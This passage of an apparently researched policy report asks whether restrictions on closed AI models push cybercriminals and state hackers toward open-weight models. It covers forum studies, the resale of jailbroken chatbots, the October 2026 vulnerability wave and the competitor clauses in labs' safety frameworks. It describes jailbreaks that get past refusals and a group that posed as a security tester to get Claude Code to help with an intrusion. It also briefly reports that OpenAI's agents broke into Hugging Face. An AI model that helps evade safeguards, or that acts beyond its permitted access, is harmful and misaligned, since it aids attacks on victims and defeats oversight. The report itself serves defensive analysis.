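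Some hijacking also keeps misuse on closed models. The operators of the agent Symantec described were apparently willing to use either closed or self-hosted models. The agent looked for company gateways to paid AI accounts as well as for self-hosted models, and its instructions included a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past refusals) for commercial models.

### What forum users run

The largest academic study of criminal forums found little successful use of AI of any kind. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts. A keyword search returned 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 10, 2025. They tracked topics across the whole set by computer and analysed about 3,200 threads by hand. One of the three researchers also read more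 than 20,000 other discussions.

Most of the forum users who had adopted AI used mainstream products. They traded accounts for the main chatbot services, asked for help evading bans and looked for cheap premium access when they hit usage limits. Those who benefited from using AI for programming mostly had the skills already, and often used it for their day jobs or hobbies. Beginners did better with ready-made scripts. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability, and almost no discussion of agents running the logistics of a criminal business.

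The study also describes something close to displacement. From late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots were hard to find and stopped working within days or a week. Many reported that DeepSeek was less strict. Users then turned to discussing jailbreaks for offline open models, which keep working because nobody updates the model. But these models were generally much worse, ran slowly and needed substantial hardware. The displacement argument implies this pattern when the available alternative is weak. Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails add enough friction to stop novices from working at scale, though they don't expect guardrails to deter motivated attackers.

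Criminals had tried open models before that. One heavily publicised chatbot for cybercrime closed after a short time, and people claiming to be its developers wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" built on GPT-J 6B, an early open model with six billion parameters. They added that anyone could have achieved the same or better by jailbreaking ChatGPT to evade its safeguards.

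Other research also found that resale is common. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* describes a study co-written by the criminologist Benoît Dupont, in which many criminal AI products were mainstream models resold through a bot or gateway with a jailbreak attached. Some sellers offered to host models for clients who lacked the equipment. A buyer might therefore use an open-weight model without knowing it, or pay for an "evil" model that is really ChatGPT. The number of products is also a poor guide to the number of models behind them. Hughes and colleagues cite 2023 work by Lin and colleagues, which found that 212 such services ran on eight underlying models.

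Security companies' surveys are harder to check but show a similar mixture. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found sellers offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to buyers who needed help with basic setup. ReliaQuest reports that criminals are jailbreaking commercial models, buying discounted accounts or "shifting to uncensored open-weight models", but does not say how many do each. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026) quoted an analyst who said hacker forum users regularly compare models and trade jailbreaks.

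The forum study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it leaves out closed groups, organised gangs and state hackers, who have the most money for hardware. It also ends in December 2025, six months before GLM-5.2 came out, so the forum users judged weaker open models than those available now.

Hughes and colleagues also interpret silence on the forums inconsistently. They reason that if AI tools worked well for hacking, the forums would be full of guides and products. Yet when talk of automated article writing declined, they suggested that the methods had matured and no longer needed discussion. Users reported successes with articles and mostly complaints with criminal chatbots, which gives some grounds for treating the two differently. But a hacker with a working local model has good reason to keep quiet about it.

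### Fraud and scams

Forum users had the most success using AI for fraud and low-grade moneymaking. They mass-produced blogs to collect advertising revenue, wrote e-books, promoted cryptocurrency schemes and ran fake romantic or sexual conversations. Several of these activities were already heavily automated, and operators used models to vary the text so that platforms would not detect that it came from a bot.

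Open models also come up on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied. One user described people who loaded a "local AI" with a fake profile, photographs and videos and let it answer victims' messages. The same user said these bots were easy to spot by asking a complicated question. Other users thought victims had grown so wary of automated chat that a real person could charge more. A stronger model might be harder to spot, but it would probably make victims warier.

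Many of these schemes earned at most a few hundred dollars a week, which wouldn't pay for the machines that run the largest open-weight models. People running such schemes would have to use a small local model, a cheap hosted service or a resold account. Any of these might be enough if the scheme only needs passable messages.

Organised fraud may be different. Dupont's study found sellers advertising AI calling systems that ring victims and handle the conversation, and ReliaQuest lists specialists who build AI call centres. In the forums they read, Hughes and colleagues found mostly speculation about using cloned voices and faked video in commercial fraud, and they think such use is confined to more professional groups. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) finds that criminals use AI to speed up routine work such as drafting phishing messages, but that fully autonomous hacking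 has not caught on as expected. None of these surveys gives the share of fraud that runs on open-weight models.

### Analysts who report a shift

Analysts who follow state-backed and organised groups describe a clearer shift to open-weight models. At a Google Cloud and Accenture briefing during the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers said that threat groups were turning to these models to get around the guardrails on closed ones, Cybersecurity Dive reported. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, suggested avoiding observation as another motive, asking whether an attacker would want to work "in a place where you could potentially be observed".

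The report of the briefing gives no figures, so the claim could apply to a handful of groups or to most of them. The analysts presumably know of cases they can't discuss. Google's finding that UNC6508 ran a model inside its victims' cloud systems is consistent with the desire for privacy. Google sells closed models and security services, so readers have reason to want the underlying numbers.

The analysts' account is consistent with the forum study by Hughes and colleagues, which covered mostly low-skilled people up to the end of 2025. In August 2026 the analysts were describing groups that can afford equipment and have more to lose from being watched. Displacement could be common among these groups and rare among low-skilled people. That would be worse than the same average rate spread evenly, because the skilled groups do more damage per campaign.

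### The claim that attacks doubled

*Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, states that Chinese hackers more than doubled their attacks by adopting DeepSeek. The entry's summary is AI-generated from news coverage. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AI is assisting cyberattacks* traces the figure to a Bloomberg report of August 24, 2026, and credits Taiwanese researchers.

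NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* is a syndicated copy of the Bloomberg story. In it, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 says that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. The story doesn't give the earlier number of attacks, the period of the increase or TeamT5's definition of an attack. TeamT5's claim was about AI in general, and the firm couldn't always tell which model the hackers had used, but the OECD's headline presents it as a claim about DeepSeek.

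Even a well-documented doubling in attacks wouldn't measure displacement, because the same groups might also have doubled their attacks by using Claude, if they had been able to use it freely, or by hiring more people. TeamT5 also obtained hackers' scripts and logs in recent months, and better access to evidence can by itself raise the number of attacks counted.

The interviews in the story are more useful than the headline number. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, said that Western models are "highly sought-after" but that their stricter guardrails take much more effort to bypass. If he is right, controls on closed models led some hackers to settle for DeepSeek, which is displacement. But he also called DeepSeek relatively powerful, and the researchers mentioned its low running cost. They had seen no incident involving the more capable Kimi K3, which they think is too expensive for hackers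 to run. One group still used a closed model, posing as an engineer doing security tests to get Claude Code to help it move through a Taiwanese technology company's systems.

### Why counting cases gives the wrong answer

Comparing published cases on closed and open-weight models is an unreliable way to estimate displacement. Developers of closed models can search their own records and publish some of what they find, whereas private use of open-weight models usually comes to light only when an operator makes a mistake.

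A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose operators run 60 campaigns on closed models and 40 on self-hosted ones. Closed-model developers detect and publish half of the campaigns on their models, and outside researchers find 5% of the self-hosted campaigns, so the public record contains 30 closed cases and 2 self-hosted ones. The developers then tighten their controls, and 30 campaigns leave the closed models. Of these, 20 move to self-hosted models and 10 stop. If every campaign does equal harm, the displacement rate is 67%. But the public record now contains 15 closed cases, down 15, and 3 self-hosted ones, up one, which looks like a displacement rate of 7%.

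The error can also be an overestimate. Suppose all 30 campaigns stop, but researchers have become interested in open-weight models and now find 20% of the self-hosted campaigns. Reported self-hosted cases rise from 2 to 8 and the apparent rate is 40%, even though no campaign has moved to a self-hosted model.

Correcting for this would require knowing what fraction of self-hosted campaigns researchers find, which nobody knows. Companies that host open-weight models could narrow the gap by publishing the same kind of misuse reports as closed developers, although these would still leave out models run on private hardware. Criminal markets offer indirect measures. Dupont suggests tracking how often underground sales listings claim to use AI. Hughes and colleagues propose following the prices of services that produce sexual images of real people without consent, one of which charged a dollar a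 picture in 2023. The price should rise if safeguards are making such images harder to produce, and fall if a free model can produce them just as well.

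## What happened after GLM-5.3 was released

Researchers can also look for displacement by comparing attacks before and after a capable model becomes free to download. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August 2026, nearly five months after Anthropic withheld a similar model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. If Anthropic's restrictions had been preventing many attacks, some of those attacks might have occurred in the autumn.

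### From Project Glasswing to the GLM-5.3 weights

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. According to *Claude Mythos #2*, a post on the blog thezvi, the defenders were large companies and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations, and promised to report on progress after 90 days. In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser.

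*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that more than 10,000 flaws were found through Glasswing and describes this as a head start over attackers. But a flaw stays dangerous until its maintainer fixes it and users install the fix. Microsoft's July update gives some idea of how many flaws were being fixed. Ullrich (2026), in *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*, counted 622 vulnerabilities, 62 of them critical, plus 427 in the code underlying Microsoft's Edge browser. Attackers were already using two of the 622. The totals don't separate flaws that Glasswing participants found from the rest.

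Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Axios reported that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them rated high or critical. The arrangement resembled Glasswing but gave defenders two weeks instead of nearly five months.

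The comparison depends on how close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's tests found the two close, and US government testers estimated that GLM-5.3 was around four months behind leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. That would put GLM-5.3 roughly level with April's best closed models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it further back, at a level closed models had reached before Mythos Preview. If Barry is right, nobody could download a true equivalent of Mythos Preview that autumn, and a lack of disasters would be less reassuring.

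### Lambert's prediction and his revision

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in the early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which he thought had reached the same level of ability. More than a month after its release, he saw little public sign that much had changed. He still expected such a release to clearly increase security incidents, but by accelerating an existing trend rather than causing a sudden jump in risk.

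Lambert was answering warnings from April. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos. Anthropic wrote that such capabilities would soon spread and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected "chaos" because attackers would have zero-day exploits for essentially all software. Lambert considers Mowshowitz's warning more reasonable than the other two.

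He described the warnings as a falsifiable prediction, but the passages he quoted gave neither a deadline nor a level of damage. His own prediction that things would be "fine" was equally vague because it allowed for more incidents. A large rise in hacking that stopped short of disabling public services could fit both predictions.

In the spring, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert called an open model at Mythos's level a more nuanced case than earlier scares about open weights. After a run of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he and Florian Brand discussed in the podcast episode *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026) whether they had been wrong.

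On October 30 he published a partial revision. He largely stood by the claim but was "nervous about it". He expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, and was no longer sure that "fine" described it. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a new period of instability. So far, he wrote, the chaos had affected only organisations running large digital products. He took a Wall Street Journal report of overstretched incident responders as a sign that the system was working. The report could equally mean that responders had little capacity left for anything worse.

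### The October disclosures

Five major security problems became public between October 16 and 23, according to *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* by Hacktron, a security company that uses AI to find and exploit software flaws. Some people called the month "Black October". The most widespread problem, PHP2Shell, was a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) explains that an attacker could run code on a server without logging in, before the website's own software handled the request.

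The other problems affected the widely used compression format Brotli, the home film-streaming software Plex, the code-storage service GitLab, and eMudhra, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. The table also includes an earlier GitLab flaw that attackers were targeting at the time.

| Problem | Fixed or contained | Attacks | Confirmed damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | October 21 | One attempt on October 17, widespread attempts after disclosure | 24 firewalls taken over |
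| Brotli | October 21 | US government lists it as exploited | Few public details |
| Plex | Early August | From October 17 | Cryptocurrency miners and proxy malware, number of servers unknown |
| GitLab, earlier flaw | October 12 | Attempts, including one on Alpine Linux | None confirmed at Alpine |
| GitLab, later flaw | October 21 | None reported | None reported |
| eMudhra keys | October 17 | None confirmed | None confirmed |

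Several of these problems were alarming but caused little or no known damage. Even for PHP2Shell, attempts far outnumbered confirmed break-ins, and the cloud-security company Wiz had seen no complete, successful attack in its own data. The main exception was the 24 firewalls, which were in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Two belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The security company Dream Research discovered the campaign, and Unit 42, part of the company that makes the firewalls, verified the attackers' tools and reported results.

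The Alpine Linux case shows how easily an attempt can be counted as an incident. Arghire wrote in *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (2026) that hackers had exploited a GitLab flaw. The Hacker News called it an attempt in *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux's GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026). Alpine found no evidence that the attacker had succeeded but couldn't rule it out, so even if nobody got in, it had to rebuild its server, reset every password and replace GitLab's secret keys.

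Defensive measures also caused disruption on a larger scale. In *Is this the new cyber normal?*, the software developer Drew Silcock (2026) describes operators shutting down servers in response to PHP2Shell, and lists DeviantArt, much of the UK government and Japanese banking systems among those affected. Such outages belong in an account of harm, even though they can happen without a break-in.

### Tracing the flaws and the attacks to models

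Closed models helped defenders find PHP2Shell. Silcock reports that two teams used GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to discover the flaws and build exploits for them. One team was at the security company Calif, working within an OpenAI programme, and the other was at Wiz, which Google owns. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* attributes almost every recent high-profile exploit, including those for GitLab, to researchers with access to leading closed models, and reports nothing comparable from open ones. But unlike researchers, criminals don't publish their exploits or take credit for them, so a list of high-profile exploits would miss most malicious use of open-weight models.

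An attacker could still use an open-weight model to exploit a flaw that a closed model had found. To test this, Hacktron gave five models a working PHP2Shell exploit and asked them to adapt it to a different kind of server. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours for $100, and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six hours for $131. GLM-5.3 got the exploit working locally but hadn't broken into the remote server after 20 hours. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash didn't complete the first stage.

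Hacktron suggests that this gap may be helping to limit attacks. If adapting the exploit to each target requires a leading closed model, most criminals with only open-weight models will fail. However, the experiment reports only one result per model on one main target, and no expert attacker corrected the models' mistakes. An expert might have been able to complete GLM-5.3's unfinished work. Hacktron also offers an explanation unrelated to model ability: stolen data is often hard to sell, and criminals risk prison. Either explanation would account for few break-ins among many vulnerable servers.

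The public evidence doesn't show that the firewall campaign used an open-weight model. Dream Research found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' infrastructure but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. If AI did write it, Hacktron's results make it plausible that the model was closed.

The timing of the Plex attacks is a small hint that attackers weren't using GLM-5.3 to its full potential. Plex published a fix in early August, and from the end of that month anyone could have downloaded GLM-5.3 and used it to search the fix for the underlying flaws. But the known attacks didn't begin until October 17, a day after a public write-up of the flaws, which suggests that attackers relied on the write-up. Earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed, however, and working backwards from a fix is harder for Plex because its source code is private.

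Other attacks in the autumn probably involved open-weight models. The Cairn campaign began on September 25, but its operator appears to have used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the case is weak evidence of the effect of releasing GLM-5.3. Before the GLM-5.3 weights were public, Axios had reported that Dream Research found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The trend had therefore started before the release, and attributing every open-weight attack after August to GLM-5.3 would overstate its effect.

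### Other explanations for the October wave

Defenders' greater use of closed models explains the rise in disclosures better than the release of GLM-5.3. Microsoft disclosed 622 vulnerabilities six weeks before the release of the GLM-5.3 weights. Serious attacks on newly disclosed flaws also preceded it, including the WordPress attacks Ullrich (2026) reported in *WordPress Exploitation Underway* on July 20. The Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies had already warned in June that AI was speeding up cyber threats, according to Risky Biz.

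The history of PHP2Shell also fits this explanation. A 2024 audit had identified one of the two flaws, but PHP's maintainers had other priorities, couldn't agree on a fix and didn't know how anyone would exploit it. Two years later, researchers using closed models turned it into a working exploit. Glasswing and similar programmes exist to uncover such flaws, so disclosures can rise because defenders are doing more, even while the software gets safer.

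Disclosure can also lead to attacks. Silcock argues that people now use AI models to examine a program's code as soon as they hear of a security fix, and work backwards from the change to an exploit. GLM-5.3 did this with Firefox in Epoch AI's experiment, though *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) makes no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence. An open-weight model could therefore help people attack flaws that it couldn't have found itself.

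Human mistakes also helped attackers exploit PHP2Shell. After news of the flaws leaked, PHP's maintainers moved the fix up from October 22 to October 21. The PHP Foundation blamed Calif for leaking a video of the exploit and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours before the agreed time. The leaks may not explain every early attack. Amazon recorded an attempt on October 17, four days before public disclosure, and doesn't know how the attacker got the details.

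Attackers may also have used closed models. Hacktron considers closed models a poor choice for criminals because the developers vet users for the most sensitive access and monitor what they do. But GTG-1002 got past Claude's refusals, and stolen or resold accounts hide who is sending the prompts. If the firewall attackers used a closed model, the case would be a failure of that developer's controls, not displacement.

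Some of the apparent wave is probably also due to increased reporting. A flaw with a memorable name attracts more coverage, and more researchers set up decoys for it, which record more attempts. Many of those attempts are worthless. When the security company ELLIO replayed one attack on the Brotli flaw in its laboratory, the final stage failed in all 50 tries. Silcock cites the security researcher LiveOverflow, who makes a similar point that AI makes it very easy to produce poor-quality exploits.

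### What the comparison can show without a control group

A simple before-and-after comparison can mistake an existing trend for the effect of a release. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI-assisted break-ins rise by 10 every month, from 40 in June to 80 in October, and that GLM-5.3 has no effect. Break-ins would still average 75 a month in September and October, up from 50 in June through August. The comparison can also miss a real effect. If new fixes would have cut monthly break-ins from 60 to 40 but attackers using the new model add 20, the total stays at 60 and the release appears harmless.

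Another problem with Lambert's claim is that he drew a conclusion about an open release in April from one in August, when defenders had already spent nearly five months using Mythos Preview to find software flaws. In April, attackers would have faced software with more of those flaws unfixed. But defenders could also have downloaded the model then, including the many who weren't part of Glasswing, so the net effect is hard to judge. PHP2Shell shows that the defenders' head start left at least one very serious problem in place.

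The events of the autumn are evidence against the most alarming forecasts. A model near Mythos Preview's level was free to download for two months, and its safeguards were weak. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them in 64 to 100% of simulated tests using simple techniques. Even so, the known damage fell well short of a general collapse. However, two months is a short time, and intruders who want to spy may stay hidden longer. Although the number of exposed machines vulnerable to PHP2Shell fell by about 67% in the first week, nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one.

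Researchers could improve the comparison by separating flaws that open-weight models can exploit from flaws that they can't. Hacktron says open models handle common web flaws well, so those could form one group and harder ones like PHP2Shell the other. Suppose attackers exploited 20 flaws in each group in the two months before a release, and then 40 common flaws and 30 hard ones in the two months after. The hard group grew by 50%. If the common group would have grown by the same amount without the release, attackers would have exploited 30 common flaws, and the other 10 might be due to the open-weight model. Researchers could repeat the exercise after each major release. The next would be the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, which Ament and colleagues expected in early November.

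Even a convincing result of this kind would measure the added risk from an open-weight model, of which displacement is only a part.

### Records that would identify the model

The official sources from this period don't identify the models that attackers used. CAISI's September 17 assessment of GLM-5.3 measured the model's ability, not its use by attackers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the PHP flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on October 26, but the catalogue doesn't track the software attackers used to exploit them. Victims' server logs help little, because a malicious request can look the same whether a person, Claude or GLM-5.3 wrote it.

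The attackers' own machines hold much better evidence. Session logs, settings and API keys can show which model they called and when, as in Unit 42's case, although the model names in them can be wrong. If an attacker has installed the model, investigators can compare the weights file with the public release to identify the exact version. Companies that host open-weight models or rent out the hardware may also have prompts or payment records.

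Developers of closed models could help even with cases that didn't involve their models. If investigators sent them the exploit from the firewall campaign, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could search their records for it. A match would identify the model. If they found nothing, an open-weight model would be more likely, but the attackers might also have written the exploit themselves or used another closed service.

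To establish displacement, investigators would need logs from the closed developer showing refused requests or a ban, and logs from the attacker showing the same work continuing on an open-weight model soon afterwards. Unit 42's case came close but lacked the date of the ban.

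## What frameworks and laws say about other developers' models

Closed developers have had to plan for competitors that release equally dangerous models with weaker protection, even though nobody has measured how much misuse such a release would attract. Under a safety framework, a competitor's model could change whether a developer's own new model counts as dangerous, or how strongly the developer has to guard it if it does.

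### Thresholds with a fixed baseline

OpenAI and Anthropic both compare their models' help with biological weapons against older technology. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that let a well-funded team develop a new weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. According to a footnote, the baseline is "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023". A new Anthropic model that gave the team this help would therefore cross the threshold even if open-weight models already offered the same help.

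OpenAI's High threshold for hacking isn't defined relative to what was available on a particular date, so a model can reach it even if other developers already offer the same ability. OpenAI considers what existing tools allow when it chooses which dangers to track, not each time it tests a model.

The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's policy, version 3.4, has no threshold for hacking. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and the automation of research. Other harms fall mainly under Anthropic's usage policy, so the account bans that ended GTG-1002's access don't depend on a threshold. The research threshold comes closest to covering hacking. Once a model crosses it, Anthropic recommends that developers show that no user, even one backed by a major state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That standard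 would presumably cover a catastrophic cyberattack but not thousands of small break-ins.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI's framework lets the company reduce its own safeguards in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. OpenAI introduced the provision in April 2025, and *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* linked it at the time to growing competitive pressure.

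Suppose OpenAI confirmed that GLM-5.3 had reached High for hacking. It could then argue that refusing certain tasks on an equally capable model prevents little harm. It would have a much weaker case for relaxing the safeguards on a stronger model, because GLM-5.3 doesn't give attackers the stronger model's extra ability. The promise to stay more protective than the competitor would hardly constrain OpenAI, since even light monitoring is more protection than a private copy of GLM-5.3 has. The condition that matters most is therefore the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself.

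These terms come from version 2 of the framework. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets new legal requirements, and wrote that the older document "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The rewrite could change or remove the clause, so version 2 is a reliable guide to OpenAI's position only up to that summer.

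### What Anthropic changed in version 3

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

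*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the policy's rewrite, notes that earlier versions also included warnings that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Under version 2, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another company passed a threshold without equivalent measures. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

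Version 3.4 has no equivalent list of conditions for weakening a particular safeguard. Instead, Anthropic can cite marginal risk (the danger its models add to what already exists) as part of its case for going ahead with a model. If it does so when industry-wide risk is high, its next Risk Report must compare its models and protections with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what Anthropic has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees Anthropic's public mission, must approve the report as well as the chief executive.

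The public may not see this reasoning before a release. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each model. It promises an additional analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but only for biological and chemical weapons, misalignment and automated research. It can also redact the reports, but must disclose that it has done so.

Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons regardless of what other companies do. These safeguards include classifiers and controls on who can get exemptions from the classifiers. The plan would still apply if an open-weight model freely answered questions that the classifiers block.

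### The competitor appendix

Anthropic included an appendix on competitors in version 3.0 and has kept it since. The appendix has three commitments, all of which push towards more caution:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If all competitors with similar models have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if it has to.
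- If one competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The first two commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. An open-weight model that hacks as well as Mythos Preview wouldn't affect them unless it also crossed that threshold. If such a model appeared without strong protection, the second commitment would no longer bind Anthropic, because it applies only if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures. The first would lapse too, since Anthropic would no longer have the lead.

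These commitments may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing on November 10 that it had met the automated research threshold, based on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. The first commitment covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but Anthropic didn't name the expected models in the filing or say when they will arrive. It says it is still evaluating the implications.

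Outsiders would struggle to check whether Anthropic is applying the appendix correctly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. According to Zinner, METR listed forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. But a reader would need those forecasts to judge whether Anthropic has a lead.

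### Google DeepMind and Meta

The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, published in April. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind identifies levels of capability that could cause severe harm without further protection. Version 3, from September 2025, added a level for harmful manipulation, so the framework covers some of the risks that OpenAI dropped when it stopped tracking persuasion. In version 2, from February 2025, Google DeepMind said its adoption of the protocols would depend partly on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, because some protections do society little good unless every relevant developer applies them. It has revised the framework twice since and may have changed this condition.

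Meta's original framework, also from February 2025, built the comparison into its thresholds. The thresholds depended on whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario, so a new Meta model might not reach them if a free competitor already enabled the same thing. This makes Meta's original thresholds the most sensitive of the four to what others have released. They also covered fraud and scams on a scale that causes widespread economic damage, a form of automated misuse that the others mostly leave to usage policies.

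Meta later adopted an Advanced AI Scaling Framework and used an updated version for its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026. Meta says the new framework defines threats, tests and thresholds for release. It may no longer include the test of unique enablement.

| Framework | How it sets thresholds | What a competitor's weaker safeguards allow | What the developer must disclose | Short quotation |
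|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Fixed capability levels, with a 2021 baseline for biology | Weaker safeguards, if overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise | The change, and evidence that its safeguards are still stronger | "may adjust" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Fixed, with a 2023 baseline for new weapons | A marginal-risk argument for going ahead | Comparison with competitors, in a periodic Risk Report | "based partly on a marginal risk analysis" |
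| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Capability levels | Version 2 made adoption partly conditional on other developers | No disclosure condition attached to that clause in version 2 | "Identify capability levels" |
| Meta, original framework (February 2025), since replaced | Relative to what is already possible | A model may fall below the threshold | No separate clause on competitors | "deployment thresholds" (from the newer framework) |

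### Whether a developer has used these clauses

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss stayed below the High threshold even after malicious fine-tuning, so it had no High-level safeguards to relax and no need for the clause on competitors. The release looks like a use of that clause because OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other models that were already free to download.

Anthropic's February rewrite is harder to classify. Anthropic removed a promise to act alone and cited competitors' behaviour as the reason, which resembles applying the old escape clause to the whole policy at once. However, it says the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful developers continue, "has not yet arisen". By its own account, it was preparing for a competitor's poor safeguards rather than responding to them.

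In its most recent decision, however, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It didn't need the competitor appendix to do this, because it had clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate (Anthropic, 2026).

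No developer clearly and publicly invoked a clause to weaken safeguards in any of these decisions. A developer could also relax a classifier or approve more customers without saying it was responding to competitors, and outsiders might not notice.

### What open-weight developers have published

GovAI counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic in publishing a framework of this kind. METR's December 2025 list of companies with such frameworks included Meta but none of the other five open-weight developers discussed here (Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba).

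Two of the missing companies, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed voluntary commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, along with Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risks and to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. This last commitment applies to both open-weight and closed models.

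Z.ai delayed releasing the GLM-5.3 weights by two weeks, as a framework might require. But it published no threshold, so outsiders can't tell what result would have made it wait longer or keep the weights private.

In its 2025 *Nature* paper on its R1 model, DeepSeek acknowledged that jailbreaks could draw out dangerous content and that further training could remove the model's protections. It rated R1's safety as moderate on its own and higher when combined with a separate risk control system. DeepSeek doesn't commit in the paper to withholding a future model that is too dangerous.

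Meta has moved back and forth on releasing weights. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes Muse Spark as the company's first model without open weights. In August 2026, Meta announced that it would focus on open-weight models. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that Meta released one called Muse Glimmer and promised the weights of a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks.

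Meta tested the original Muse Spark before and after adding safeguards. The results with safeguards better reflect what customers can do with a closed model, but the results without them matter more for an open-weight release. Even those may understate what the model can do if an attacker trains it further.

### Before and after the download

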